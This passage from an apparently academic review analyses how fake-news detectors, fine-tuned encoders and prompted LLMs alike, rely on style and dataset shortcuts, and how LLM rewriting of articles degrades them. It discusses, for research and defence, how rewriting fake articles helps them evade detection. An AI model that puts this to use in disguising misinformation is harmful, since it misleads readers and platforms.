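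Altered meaning alone cannot explain DeBERTa's low score. Without the link, DeBERTa was 75.8 per cent accurate. If Llama 3 had changed the true label of every test text, a perfectly robust detector with that accuracy would still match 24.2 per cent of the old labels, but DeBERTa matched only 6.4 per cent.

The tests on restyled news articles separate these explanations less well. RoBERTa's macro-F1 of 52 on LUN is close to the expected score both for a detector with several content cues and one strong style cue that has been reversed, and for a detector that finds the new articles completely unfamiliar. A score clearly below chance would be the strongest sign of a reversed shortcut, but none of the RoBERTa scores on the restyled sets is that low. Training also updated all of these detectors' weights, so distorted features may have added to the drop in performance. Measuring how much they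 added would require training one detector with a frozen encoder and another with a fully fine-tuned encoder on the same articles, then comparing their drops on the same rewrites.

Some results suggest that detectors learn shortcuts. In the GossipCop tests by Tahmasebi and colleagues, reversing the sentiment of real and fake articles hurt detection much more than making every article neutral. If unfamiliar LLM prose were the main problem, both changes should have hurt detection by similar amounts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it involves two different encoders.

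Altered meaning can't be the whole explanation either, because DeBERTa's performance fell far more than RoBERTa's on the same rewrites in Mehdiyev's test. It could still explain part of the drop on the tabloid versions of real articles, whose claims Wu and colleagues did not check.

A better test would be to restyle articles to match their labels, making fake articles more like a tabloid and real ones more like a mainstream newspaper. Accuracy should rise above the score on the original articles if detectors rely on that contrast, and fall if unfamiliar wording or altered claims are the problem. Accuracy rose towards 100 per cent in a comparable condition of the AntiVax experiment, but the four restyled sets by Wu and colleagues contain only articles restyled against their labels.

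## How benchmark construction raises clean accuracy

The robustness gap is the difference between a detector's accuracy on clean text and its accuracy on reworded text, and the clean score can be misleading too. If a detector scores 99 per cent because every real article in its dataset came from one news agency, that score does not measure how well it detects false news. Part of any drop after rewording then comes from losing an advantage that the dataset gave it.

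Researchers can test for such an advantage in two ways. They can remove a cue from both the training and the test articles and train a new detector, which shows whether the dataset is still easy without the cue. They can also change the cue only in the test articles, which shows how much an existing detector depends on it. The two results can differ a lot. In the earlier worked example with one content cue, removing the 90 per cent style cue and retraining lowers accuracy by 15 points, while randomising style only in the test articles lowers the accuracy of a detector that has already learned the cue by 40.

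### Source and house style

ISOT, the corpus that Mehdiyev used to test newer paraphrasers, also circulates as "Fake and Real News". Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited ISOT with simple linear classifiers on TF-IDF features, varying the data and how it was split. (This Verma is not the first author of the WELFake paper.) The table gives F1 on the fake class, times 100, for logistic regression.

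| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The "subject" field only, without the article | 100.0 |
| Title and text, nothing removed | 99.35 |
| Duplicate articles removed | 98.65 |
| The agency's name removed | 98.86 |
| Duplicates and the agency's name removed | 98.14 |

The score in the first row is perfect because the real and fake articles have no subject labels in common. If duplicates are not removed, 19 per cent of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set. The agency's name occurs in 99.21 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. A rule that labelled an article real if it contained "(Reuters)" and fake otherwise would have an F1 of about 99.6, slightly better than the classifier given the full text.

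Yet removing the name lowered the score by only half a point. The name was an almost perfect cue, but so many other cues predict the label that a retrained classifier does nearly as well without it. After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, F1 was still 92.6. A classifier given only headlines also scored 92.6, and one trained on 543 articles instead of 27,177 scored 93.3. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while those of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "Getty", which come from picture credits and web-page layouts. A few of the strongest signs, such as "Obama" and "Republican", relate to the article's subject.

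None of these words shows whether a report is true. Potthast and colleagues found in 2018 that style can identify the kind of publisher much better than it can identify false articles. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* reports that they used style to separate hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real ones with an F1 of only 0.46.

### The same corpus with new subjects

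Verma then trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The real articles covered US politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake ones also came from different sections. The audit compared the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on the same articles. The false-alarm rates below are derived from the published scores.

| | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
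|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| F1, new subjects | 80.7 | 25.9 |
| F1, new subjects, original share of fakes | 94.3 | 68.9 |
| Real articles called fake, new subjects | 5% | 77% |

Most of the linear classifier's 18-point fall comes from a change in the mix of articles. Fakes made up 46 per cent of the random test set but only 12 per cent of the new one. In the new test, the classifier caught 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the real articles. At those rates, 1,000 articles with 461 fakes would produce about 438 correct flags and 30 false ones, while 1,000 articles with 119 fakes would produce about 113 correct flags and 48 false ones. Precision therefore drops from 94 to 70 per cent, although the classifier is no worse at telling the two classes apart. With the same share of fakes as before, the fall is about 5 points.

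DistilBERT's drop is much larger on either basis, and it occurred in all five training runs. Its F1 on held-out articles about the training subjects was 99.95, so the usual test didn't reveal the problem. On this corpus, Mehdiyev's SVM was also more robust than RoBERTa and DeBERTa when LLMs rewrote the fake articles. This suggests that a larger model can become more dependent on peculiarities of its training data, though it doesn't show that simple classifiers are safer in general.

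Verma attributes the losses mainly to publishers' habits, but the result only partly fits that explanation because the world news also came from Reuters. A detector that had learned only Reuters' house style should have accepted that news as real. DistilBERT rejected 77 per cent of it, so the model had probably also learned something about US political coverage. Verma acknowledges that the audit's split changes several things at once. A split by date, which leaves publishers and subjects largely unchanged, caused almost no loss.

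AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that can hide a failure like DistilBERT's. Called AUC in the earlier restyling tests, it is the probability that a random fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a random real one. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real articles wrongly flagged, as the threshold for answering "fake" moves from strict to lenient. An area of 50 per cent means the ranking is no better than chance, and 100 per cent means every fake scores above every real article. DistilBERT's AUROC on the new subjects was still 96.5 per cent because it ranked most pairs correctly, even though nearly all its scores were above the threshold. A platform could correct that with a new threshold, but it would need labelled articles on the new subjects to find one.

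In a final test, Verma trained on all of ISOT and tested on LIAR's political statements. AUROC was between 54 and 57 per cent, and no classifier was more accurate than always answering "real". The audit calls this the decisive test, which seems too strong. LIAR's statements are far shorter than ISOT's articles, which average 415 tokens, so the test changes the length and type of text as well as the source. Even models trained on LIAR do only a little better than guessing its most common label. Testing on another collection of full articles would be fairer.

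### Article length

Haroon's multilingual study examines a second fault, in which articles of one class are longer than those of the other. In the Urdu collection Ax-to-Grind, fake articles are more than three times as long as real ones because of how its makers gathered the texts. Haroon explains that the real articles tend to be brief news dispatches, while the fake ones tend to be longer opinion pieces from misinformation websites. In Notri-Fact, the second Urdu collection, articles of both classes are long. The table gives XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent.

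| Training set | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind | 92.9 |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact | 95.3 |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3 |
| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 50.1 |

The last row shows the collapse described earlier, in which the detector called nearly every article fake. Haroon reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for this test, but that figure matches the F1 for real articles alone. The counts of "real" and "fake" verdicts imply a macro-F1 of about 0.34, close to the roughly 0.33 that a detector would get on balanced data by always giving the same answer. The detector still failed the test, but the published figure overstates how badly.

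The difference between the two directions fits the earlier explanation that the detector had learned to treat long articles as fake, because a detector trained on Notri-Fact could not have learned that rule. But the collections also differ in subject. The most frequent words in Ax-to-Grind concern international politics, while those in Notri-Fact include "team", "match" and "film". Any feature associated with fake articles in training could produce the same collapse if it occurs throughout the new collection.

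To test how much article length had raised the clean score, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and trained a new detector. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, and he concludes that length had raised the score only marginally. But the new detector could still have used length, because real articles average 35 words and many are shorter than 50, while every fake that was longer than 50 words is now exactly 50.

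The spread of article lengths is another reason to doubt that length explains everything. The median Ax-to-Grind article has 39 tokens and the mean is 96, so a minority of very long texts raises the average. Only a tenth of the articles exceed 193 tokens. Even if all of those are fake, they make up about a fifth of the fakes, and the typical fake may not be much longer than the typical real article. A better control would cut every article in both collections to a length that nearly all of them reach, perhaps 20 words, and then repeat the transfer in both directions. If the collapse disappeared, length would be the likely cause.

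Haroon found similar failures in English, where a detector trained on WELFake was right 50.0 per cent of the time on ISOT, and one trained on ISOT was right 50.1 per cent of the time on WELFake. Length is an unlikely cause. The detector read at most 256 tokens, and the articles average 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT, so articles of both classes would often have filled its whole window. The 50.1 per cent result is also inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The reported precision implies that the detector gave almost every article the same answer, but on this version of WELFake it would then have been right about 45 or 55 per cent of the time, depending on which answer it gave, not 50.

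### Who or what wrote the text

A dataset can also tie the label to whether a person or a machine wrote the article. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to generate a fake article from the title and description of each human-written fake. They trained detectors on both kinds of fake and on human-written real articles, then tested the detectors on ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles. The table gives the percentage of GossipCop articles of each kind that the large version of each detector classified correctly.

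| Detector | Human real | Human fake | ChatGPT fake | Paraphrased real | Paraphrased real, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 90.7 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 | 89.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 | 94.1 |

RoBERTa detected almost every machine-written fake but also labelled three-quarters of the paraphrased real articles fake. All the ChatGPT-written text in RoBERTa's training data was fake, so labelling machine-written text fake was always correct there. Doing so also raised clean accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy was 84.9 per cent overall but 79.4 per cent on human-written articles alone, with real and fake weighted equally. DeBERTa's was 88.2 per cent overall and 80.1 per cent on the human-written articles.

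For the last column, Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training set. The improvement shows that the original training data caused most of the bias, but not that the detectors had begun to classify articles by whether they were true. ChatGPT made each real article by paraphrasing an existing text and each fake one by inventing a story from a title and description. These two tasks may leave different traces in the writing, which a detector could learn to tell apart.

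In a later experiment, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) changed the bias by varying the shares of human and machine text in each class of the training data. RoBERTa was fairly balanced across all four kinds of article when trained only on human-written ones. When a third of the training fakes came from ChatGPT and all the real articles came from people, it caught about 99 per cent of machine-written fakes, but its accuracy on paraphrased real articles dropped sharply.

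The bias could also favour machine-written text. When all the real training articles were ChatGPT paraphrases and all the fakes were human-written, RoBERTa caught only 4.4 per cent of machine-written fakes, so detectors do not necessarily classify machine-written text as fake. However, Su, Cardie and Nakov report a smaller bias against machine-written text even in detectors trained only on human text, which caught machine-written fakes more often than human-written ones. The detectors may have been responding to machine style, or ChatGPT's invented stories may be easier to recognise as fake.

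Training on human text did not prevent accuracy from falling on a new source either. RoBERTa's accuracy on human-written real articles was 52 points lower on PolitiFact than on GossipCop. The drop was still 44 points when the training data contained equal amounts of all four kinds of article.

### Passing both classes through the same rewriting

*Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests seven trained detectors on three datasets in two phases, changing the test data but not the detectors' weights. In the first phase, the fake articles have been rewritten by a chain of LLMs and the real ones are as published. In the second, the real articles go through the same chains, so both classes have the same machine-written register.

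The detectors appear robust in the first phase. In the second, AUROC on WELFake falls from about 99 to about 62 per cent, losing roughly three-quarters of its lead over chance, and the largest models perform close to chance. The drop is small on IFND, a collection of Indian news, and near zero on GossipCop. Using the same chains for both classes also avoids the mismatch between paraphrased real articles and invented fakes.

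The preprint concludes that in the first phase detectors recognise AI writing and mistake it for falsehood. Its claim that only truth separates the classes in the second phase isn't quite right, because names and subjects also survive a paraphrase. Rewriting a real article makes it read like machine text, but it also removes the publisher's house style, and WELFake may contain many Reuters articles. A detector trained on the original articles could accept real ones because they read like newswire copy and reject everything else. Its AUROC would then fall in the same way, even if it had learned nothing about LLMs. A detector trained with LLM-written text only in the fake class would more likely have learned the rule that Su and colleagues found.

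Having human editors rewrite the real articles in a different house style could distinguish between the two explanations. If AUROC fell as far as it does after LLM rewriting, the loss of the publisher's style would be enough to explain the result. Researchers would also need to check whether the LLM rewrites changed the articles' claims, since each LLM in the chain could alter them.

The variation between datasets agrees with other experiments in which an LLM rewrote both classes. RoBERTa lost only 3 points on GossipCop in the harshest test by Wu and colleagues, and Das and Dodge found losses of a few points on the COVID-19 set. Much of the signal that detectors use in WELFake seems to be writing style. As in the restyling tests, names and subjects that survive rewriting could explain the near-zero effect on GossipCop, and changing the subjects might have a large effect.

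The first phase is closer to an actual attempt at evasion, because an evader rewrites only fake articles. The second shows what would happen to honest publishers who use an LLM to edit their copy. Su, Cardie and Nakov note that reputable news agencies already use AI to draft or improve articles, so a detector biased against machine-written text will flag legitimate news.

### What a sound test set would hold constant

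To test whether detectors can recognise falsehood, a benchmark needs true and false articles from the same publishers. Verma suggests starting with articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, and pairing them with sound ones from the same outlet on the same topic. Each pair should also match in date and length. If an LLM rewrites one article of a pair, it should rewrite the other with the same instructions, and fact-checkers should relabel both. The untouched pair should stay in the test so that any loss of accuracy from rewriting can be measured.

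Reading the articles is not a reliable way to check this. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated whether a person or a machine had written each news text, and their average ratings for the two kinds differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. A program may still find differences that readers miss. An easier and more sensitive check is to train classifiers on features that should carry no information about truth, such as metadata, length or the publisher's name. These classifiers should score close to chance. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), which makes a related argument about detectors of machine-written text, adds genre, prompt style and collection method to the list of possible confounds.

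Clean scores on such a test would probably be far below 99 per cent. DeBERTa's scores in the sixties on the two question-and-answer datasets by Wan and colleagues are the closest existing guide, though a rough one. Testing prompted LLMs requires one more precaution, because their pretraining data may include a public benchmark and its labels. To reduce this risk, *TripleFact* tests them partly on claims gathered from the web at test time.

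## Zero-shot language models on the same rewritten articles

A zero-shot LLM isn't trained on a dataset's labels, so it can't have learned from them that Reuters articles are real or that long articles are fake. But on the restyled political and celebrity articles in the SheepDog sets, the performance of the LLMs that researchers have tested fell more than RoBERTa's. Several did worse than random guessing, apparently because they already associated sensational writing with falsehood.

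### Scores on unaltered texts

Fine-tuned models usually score higher than prompted ones on unaltered text, though their lead is less secure than some headline figures suggest. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had found false or mostly false. Each comment supports the claim ("belief"), corrects it ("fact-check") or does neither ("other"). RoBERTa, trained on a few hundred comments per claim, reached a macro-F1 of 0.62. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.42.

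Much of that gap comes from how the prompt described the labels. The prompted models had to choose between general phrases such as "spreads misinformation". But for a false story about a billionaire couple owning California's water, the annotators' definition of belief included any comment expressing outrage at billionaires. RoBERTa could learn that convention from examples, while the prompt gave no hint of it. When Lee and colleagues used labels written for each claim, Sonnet scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.54 on the three claims, compared with 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56 for RoBERTa. The lead of fine-tuning shrank from 12 points to about 5. Lee and colleagues conclude that this lead is concentrated in the belief class, but with the specific labels Sonnet's average F1 for belief was 0.55, about level with RoBERTa's 0.52. (They wrote those labels after reading the annotated comments, so the prompted models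 had some help.)

The task is also different. It involves sorting replies by their attitude to a claim rather than deciding whether an article is real or fake, and nobody reworded the comments.

Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, presented at a 2026 conference on web and social media. They used ten datasets in five languages and several ways of prompting, including worked examples and a detailed rulebook. Fine-tuning gave better results than prompting in 28 of 33 cases. On headlines from FakeNewsNet, Mistral Nemo had an F1 of 0.623 when prompted to reason step by step and 0.855 after fine-tuning. The prompted version was right 68.0 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "true" would be right 74 per cent of the time. RoBERTa-large scored 0.893 on these headlines, and the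 best detector was a fine-tuned LLM, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which scored 0.945. Maggini and colleagues used only small open models and did not test rewording.

Fine-tuning partly teaches a model how the dataset was built. All the real articles in GossipCop come from E! Online, for example, and a model can't learn that this matters without seeing the labels. Prompted models should therefore compare better with fine-tuned ones on datasets whose construction reveals less about the labels. One such dataset is LIAR, in which PolitiFact's editors judged every statement. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Pelrine and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, without any training examples, outperformed a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on LIAR.

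Singh and colleagues found that two prompted models did better than RoBERTa and DeBERTa on LUN, whose test articles may come from publishers that are missing from the training set. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) was right 86.9 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) 88.7 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for RoBERTa and 84.0 per cent for DeBERTa. The same two LLMs did much worse than RoBERTa on the other datasets, scoring 74 to 77 per cent on PolitiFact, where RoBERTa scored 88, and 60 to 62 per cent on GossipCop, where it scored 74.

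### Two results that seem to conflict

Wan and colleagues also prompted the LLMs Mistral and Llama 3 in the experiment where DeBERTa fell to 6.4 per cent. The table gives their average accuracy over the same 16 datasets, in per cent.

| Texts | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| General rewriting instructions | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tone | 54.3 | 56.4 |
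| Word choice | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Author's age | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| Author's gender | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The largest loss is 2.0 points for Mistral and 6.2 for Llama 3. Wan and colleagues conclude that LLM-based detectors remain robust.

Wu and colleagues got very different macro-F1 scores on the four SheepDog sets, in which real articles are rewritten to read like a tabloid and fake ones like a mainstream outlet.

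| Model and dataset | Original | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, PolitiFact | 69.61 | 42.13 | 43.44 | 56.61 | 58.17 |
| GPT-3.5, GossipCop | 56.30 | 39.59 | 38.67 | 48.44 | 47.38 |
| GPT-3.5, LUN | 79.97 | 59.63 | 61.24 | 65.74 | 67.43 |
| Llama 2, PolitiFact | 63.15 | 33.24 | 34.48 | 53.64 | 55.45 |
| Llama 2, GossipCop | 53.54 | 25.79 | 26.06 | 37.07 | 37.40 |
| Llama 2, LUN | 70.97 | 32.64 | 33.00 | 50.81 | 51.33 |

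On set A, GPT-3.5 lost 27 points on PolitiFact and 17 on GossipCop, while RoBERTa lost 11 and 3. On LUN, however, GPT-3.5 lost 20 points and RoBERTa lost 30, which left GPT-3.5 about 7 points ahead. Wu and colleagues describe LLMs as inferior to trained detectors, which is true of most of their results but not of this one on LUN.

Llama 2 did worse than guessing on set A, with macro-F1 scores of 33.24, 25.79 and 32.64 on the three datasets. On balanced data, a detector that always gives the same answer is right half the time and has a macro-F1 of 33.3. No detector with an accuracy of 50 per cent or more can score lower, so Llama 2's accuracy was below 50 per cent on all three.

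Prompted detectors had looked vulnerable to machine-written text before either experiment. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Chen and Shu that LLM-generated misinformation is generally harder to detect. The models behind that finding are now outdated, and it doesn't apply to every detector. The encoders that Su and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's fake articles caught nearly all of them.

### Why the two experiments disagree

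Wan and colleagues reverse a link that the detector learned in training but a prompted model never learned. The small losses of Mistral and Llama 3 confirm that they lack this link, but don't show how well either model would perform if someone reversed an association it already had.

The low starting scores also make the losses look smaller than they are, and a detector that starts close to chance isn't robust in any useful sense just because it loses few points. If the classes are roughly balanced on average, Llama 3 began 8.8 points above chance and was only 2.6 points above it after the change of sentiment, so it lost about 70 per cent of its lead over chance. Mistral began only 3.9 points above chance and lost about half of that.

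The models' low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain why their scores barely changed, because a model that starts low can still fall a long way. In the study by Singh and colleagues, Llama 3's accuracy on unaltered GossipCop articles was 59.6 per cent, almost the same as its 58.8 per cent average in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, but it fell to 32.8 per cent on the most damaging SheepDog set. A model can score close to 50 per cent because it is guessing, or because it follows a cue that is right only slightly more often than wrong. In the second case, reversing the cue can greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

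The better explanation is that the two studies paired style with veracity differently, so the same model could produce both published results. Suppose that a prompted model associates sensational writing with falsehood. Every article in the SheepDog sets contradicts that association, because all the real articles have become sensational and all the fake ones sober. Wan and colleagues ran each experiment with both pairings and averaged the results, so higher accuracy when the negative texts are fake can offset lower accuracy when they are real. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time when style matches the association, and 30 per cent when style contradicts it, would average 55 per cent in their experiment but score 30 per cent on the SheepDog sets.

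The SheepDog scores fit this account. Rewriting real articles in the style of The Sun instead of the National Enquirer raised GPT-3.5's score on PolitiFact by about 14 points and Llama 2's by about 20. Rewriting fake articles in the style of The New York Times instead of CNN changed either score by less than 2 points. For the second version of GPT-3.5 that Wu and colleagues tested, the choice between CNN and The New York Times made no difference on PolitiFact (43.90 on both A and B, 54.21 on both C and D). How much the rewriting lowers scores therefore depends heavily on how lurid the real articles become. As with RoBERTa on LUN, a good part of the drop must come from real articles being labelled fake.

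Sentiment, the change that hurt both models most in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, fits too. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, a later version of Llama 3, labelled real celebrity articles as fake after either a positive or a negative rewrite. If Llama 3 also treats any strong emotion as a sign of fakery, both pairings push it towards calling everything fake, and its accuracy moves towards 50 per cent. Averaging the two pairings would not cancel this effect, although it would hide a bias against negative writing alone.

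Llama 3's losses on author's age and gender are larger than its losses on tone and word choice. The age and gender losses need a different explanation, because the two versions of each text were nearly identical in style. Wan and colleagues mention that the rewriting model, also a version of Llama 3, often refused the age and gender instructions when the text was false, replying that it could not rewrite misinformation. If some refusals stayed in the data, the prompted detector had to judge texts that no longer contained the claim.

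This reconciliation is an inference, since the two studies also used different prompts, models and texts. Wan and colleagues could test it without new data by reporting the two pairings separately. If it is right, a prompted model should score clearly lower when the real texts are the informal or emotional ones than when the fake texts are.

### Wrong and still confident

Singh and colleagues tested newer models than Wu and colleagues had on the four SheepDog sets, and recorded confidence as well as accuracy. They asked Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to answer A or B. A meant "real" for about half of the articles and "fake" for the rest, so that a habit of answering A could not distort the results. The letters kept the same meanings for an article and its rewrites. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its answer.

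They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. The calculation sorts the verdicts into ten equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average confidence in each range with the share of verdicts that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

In this formula, n is the total number of verdicts, n_m is the number in range m, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and average confidence in that range. Suppose a model gives 70 of 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95 and the other 30 with an average of 0.65, and is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.26. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The measure ignores the sign of each difference, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

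The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average accuracy over sets A to D and the ECE after rewriting were calculated from the published ratios and differences.

| Model and dataset | Original | Average, A to D | Worst set | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, PolitiFact | 74.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 0.120 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3, LUN | 86.9 | 48.6 | 37.1 | 0.016 | 0.335 |
| Llama 3, GossipCop | 59.6 | 36.7 | 32.8 | 0.173 | 0.451 |
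| Qwen2.5, PolitiFact | 76.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 0.182 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5, LUN | 88.7 | 53.3 | 40.7 | 0.070 | 0.403 |
| Qwen2.5, GossipCop | 62.3 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 0.289 | 0.558 |
| Mistral, PolitiFact | 74.4 | 51.6 | 36.7 | 0.075 | 0.330 |
| Mistral, LUN | 77.3 | 50.6 | 40.3 | 0.048 | 0.302 |
| Mistral, GossipCop | 58.5 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 0.176 | 0.404 |

Averaged over the four sets, the prompted models' accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 per cent of its original value. On the worst set, it was below 50 per cent in all nine cases, and the shortfall was too large to be explained by chance, even on PolitiFact's 90 articles. RoBERTa's scores never fell that far on the same sets. Its lowest macro-F1 was about 52, on LUN, which is close enough to chance that unfamiliar wording could explain it. The prompted models' scores are too low to be explained by unfamiliar wording alone.

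These results also rule out one possible flaw in the test as the full explanation for the drop. When GPT-3.5 rewrote real articles as tabloid stories, it may have exaggerated enough to make some of them false. Suppose it made all of them false. A model unaffected by the new style would then flag the same share, f, of the rewritten fake and real articles. Scored against the original labels, it would be right on f of the fakes and 1 − f of the real articles, which averages 50 per cent for any f. False claims in the rewritten real articles could therefore explain a fall to 50 per cent, but not to 33.

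In every row, the rise in ECE is within about 6 points of the fall in accuracy, as happens when a model's confidence hardly responds to its mistakes. Confidence did fall a little in at least one case, Llama 3 on LUN. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so Llama 3's average confidence was between 85 and 89 per cent on the original articles and at most 82 per cent on the restyled ones, while its accuracy fell by 38 points. A platform that used the model's confidence to decide which articles to send to a human moderator would get little warning of a drop that size.

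Singh and colleagues also examined how confidence develops inside the models. An LLM processes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these three. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to each layer's intermediate result, as if the model had stopped there. On original articles, an answer emerged at about layer 22 of 32, and confidence then rose above accuracy until the last few layers lowered it. On restyled articles, confidence stayed above accuracy through the final layer. This shows where the miscalibration appears, but not that the last layers cause it, since Singh and colleagues did not alter the layers.

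The study doesn't count errors separately for real and fake articles. An evader wants to know how many disguised fakes got through, but the published accuracy also counts real articles that the model rejected. The only clue is indirect and comes from Llama 3, which was right about 37 per cent of the time on LUN sets A and B and about 59 per cent on C and D. By the same reasoning as for RoBERTa on LUN, this overall gap of 22 points means a gap of about 44 points among the real articles, so false alarms are a large part of the damage here too.

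### Sober and sensational rewrites

A second comparison in the same study separates the styles. Singh and colleagues used the training articles, and Wu and colleagues had published four GPT-3.5 versions of each: two in a sober tone ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and two in a lurid one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). This time, real and fake articles were rewritten in the same ways, so tone could become uninformative but could not point to the wrong label.

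Rewriting the articles in a sober style did little harm. Expected calibration error (ECE) changed by between −0.026 and +0.100 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy on GossipCop rose by about 2 per cent of its original value. Rewriting them in a lurid style raised ECE by between 0.216 and 0.404 and cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original value.

If a model treats lurid writing as a sign of falsehood, it will call most articles fake once they are all lurid, and its accuracy will approach 50 per cent. A fall to 0.58 of an original accuracy of 87 per cent would leave it at about that level. If a sober tone counted equally strongly as a sign of truth, making every article sober should have pulled accuracy down to 50 per cent too. It did not, so lurid writing seems to count heavily against an article and sober writing only weakly in its favour.

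Without figures for each class, the apparently harmless effect of sober rewrites on average accuracy doesn't establish that disguised fakes fail to evade detection. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made GossipCop articles neutral, Llama 3.1 missed almost half of the fake articles that it had caught before. Accuracy can stay level despite such misses if the model also stops labeling some real articles as fake and catches a few fakes that it used to miss.

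Singh and colleagues most regret leaving out a control task on the same rewrites. The lurid versions might be so unlike ordinary news that a model would do worse on any task involving them. Asking the models to identify each article's topic would test this. If they identified topics as accurately in the lurid versions as in the originals but still misjudged the lurid versions' truth, the damage would be specific to judgements of truth. The control matters more for this comparison than for sets A to D because general confusion and a bias against lurid prose would both cause a fall towards 50 per cent here, while only a misleading cue would cause a fall below it.

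The results are also limited because GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites. Its sensational prose may be unusually uniform, and articles by a human tabloid writer or a newer LLM might vary more and be harder to dismiss as a group.

### One model, prompted and then trained

The prompted GPT-3.5 and the trained RoBERTa differ in both model and method. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues changed only the method. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on the original training articles, and they gave GPT-3.5 a few labelled articles in its prompt. All scores are macro-F1 on set A.

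| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 42.13 | 39.59 | 59.63 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 38.57 | 38.88 | 57.51 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 42.35 | 41.47 | 60.25 |
| Llama 2, no training | 33.24 | 25.79 | 32.64 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 36.96 | 47.83 | 34.31 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |

Including examples in the prompt made almost no difference. Using four examples raised GPT-3.5's score by at most 2 points, and using two lowered it slightly. A few articles in their usual styles don't show a model that style can be misleading, and long articles leave little room in the prompt for more.

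Fine-tuning improved Llama 2 by 22 points on GossipCop, but by only 4 on PolitiFact and 2 on LUN. Too little training may explain the small gain on PolitiFact, where one pass through 360 articles in batches of 16 updates the weights only 23 times. It can't explain the small gain on LUN, which had 6,000 training articles, nearly as many as GossipCop. The difference more plausibly depends on which cues a model can learn from each dataset. A detector can do well on LUN by recognising newswire copy, so training on it would reinforce the association that Llama 2 already seemed to have. GossipCop articles contain names and subjects that predict the label and survive a change of style, so a model that learns them doesn't have to rely on style alone.

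Whether training on a dataset makes a model more fragile depends on the dataset, but it did not make Llama 2 more fragile in any of the three cases. Llama 2's performance improved from very bad to somewhat less bad. Its scores on unaltered articles after training are not published, so the trained version's robustness gap is unknown and may have grown even as the final score improved. Wu and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to Llama 2. RoBERTa, with all of its weights trained, did much better than either version of Llama 2.

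### Frontier models and entertainment news

The closest evidence on models released around the start of 2026 comes from a study of real articles only. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* compared how often four models wrongly labeled real GossipCop articles as fake when they covered celebrity gossip and when they covered hard news, such as politics or crime. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for gossip than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

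To test whether tone was responsible, the study then rewrote real entertainment articles in the style of hard news, keeping their main claims unchanged. If GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were reacting to vivid prose, they should have judged more of the sober versions to be real. Rewriting the articles had only small and inconsistent effects on the verdicts. A sample of the models' wrong verdicts suggests two other reasons. In some, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and in others it treated entertainment journalism as a less credible kind of reporting. Both reactions concern the subject more than the wording, so rewording would not remove them.

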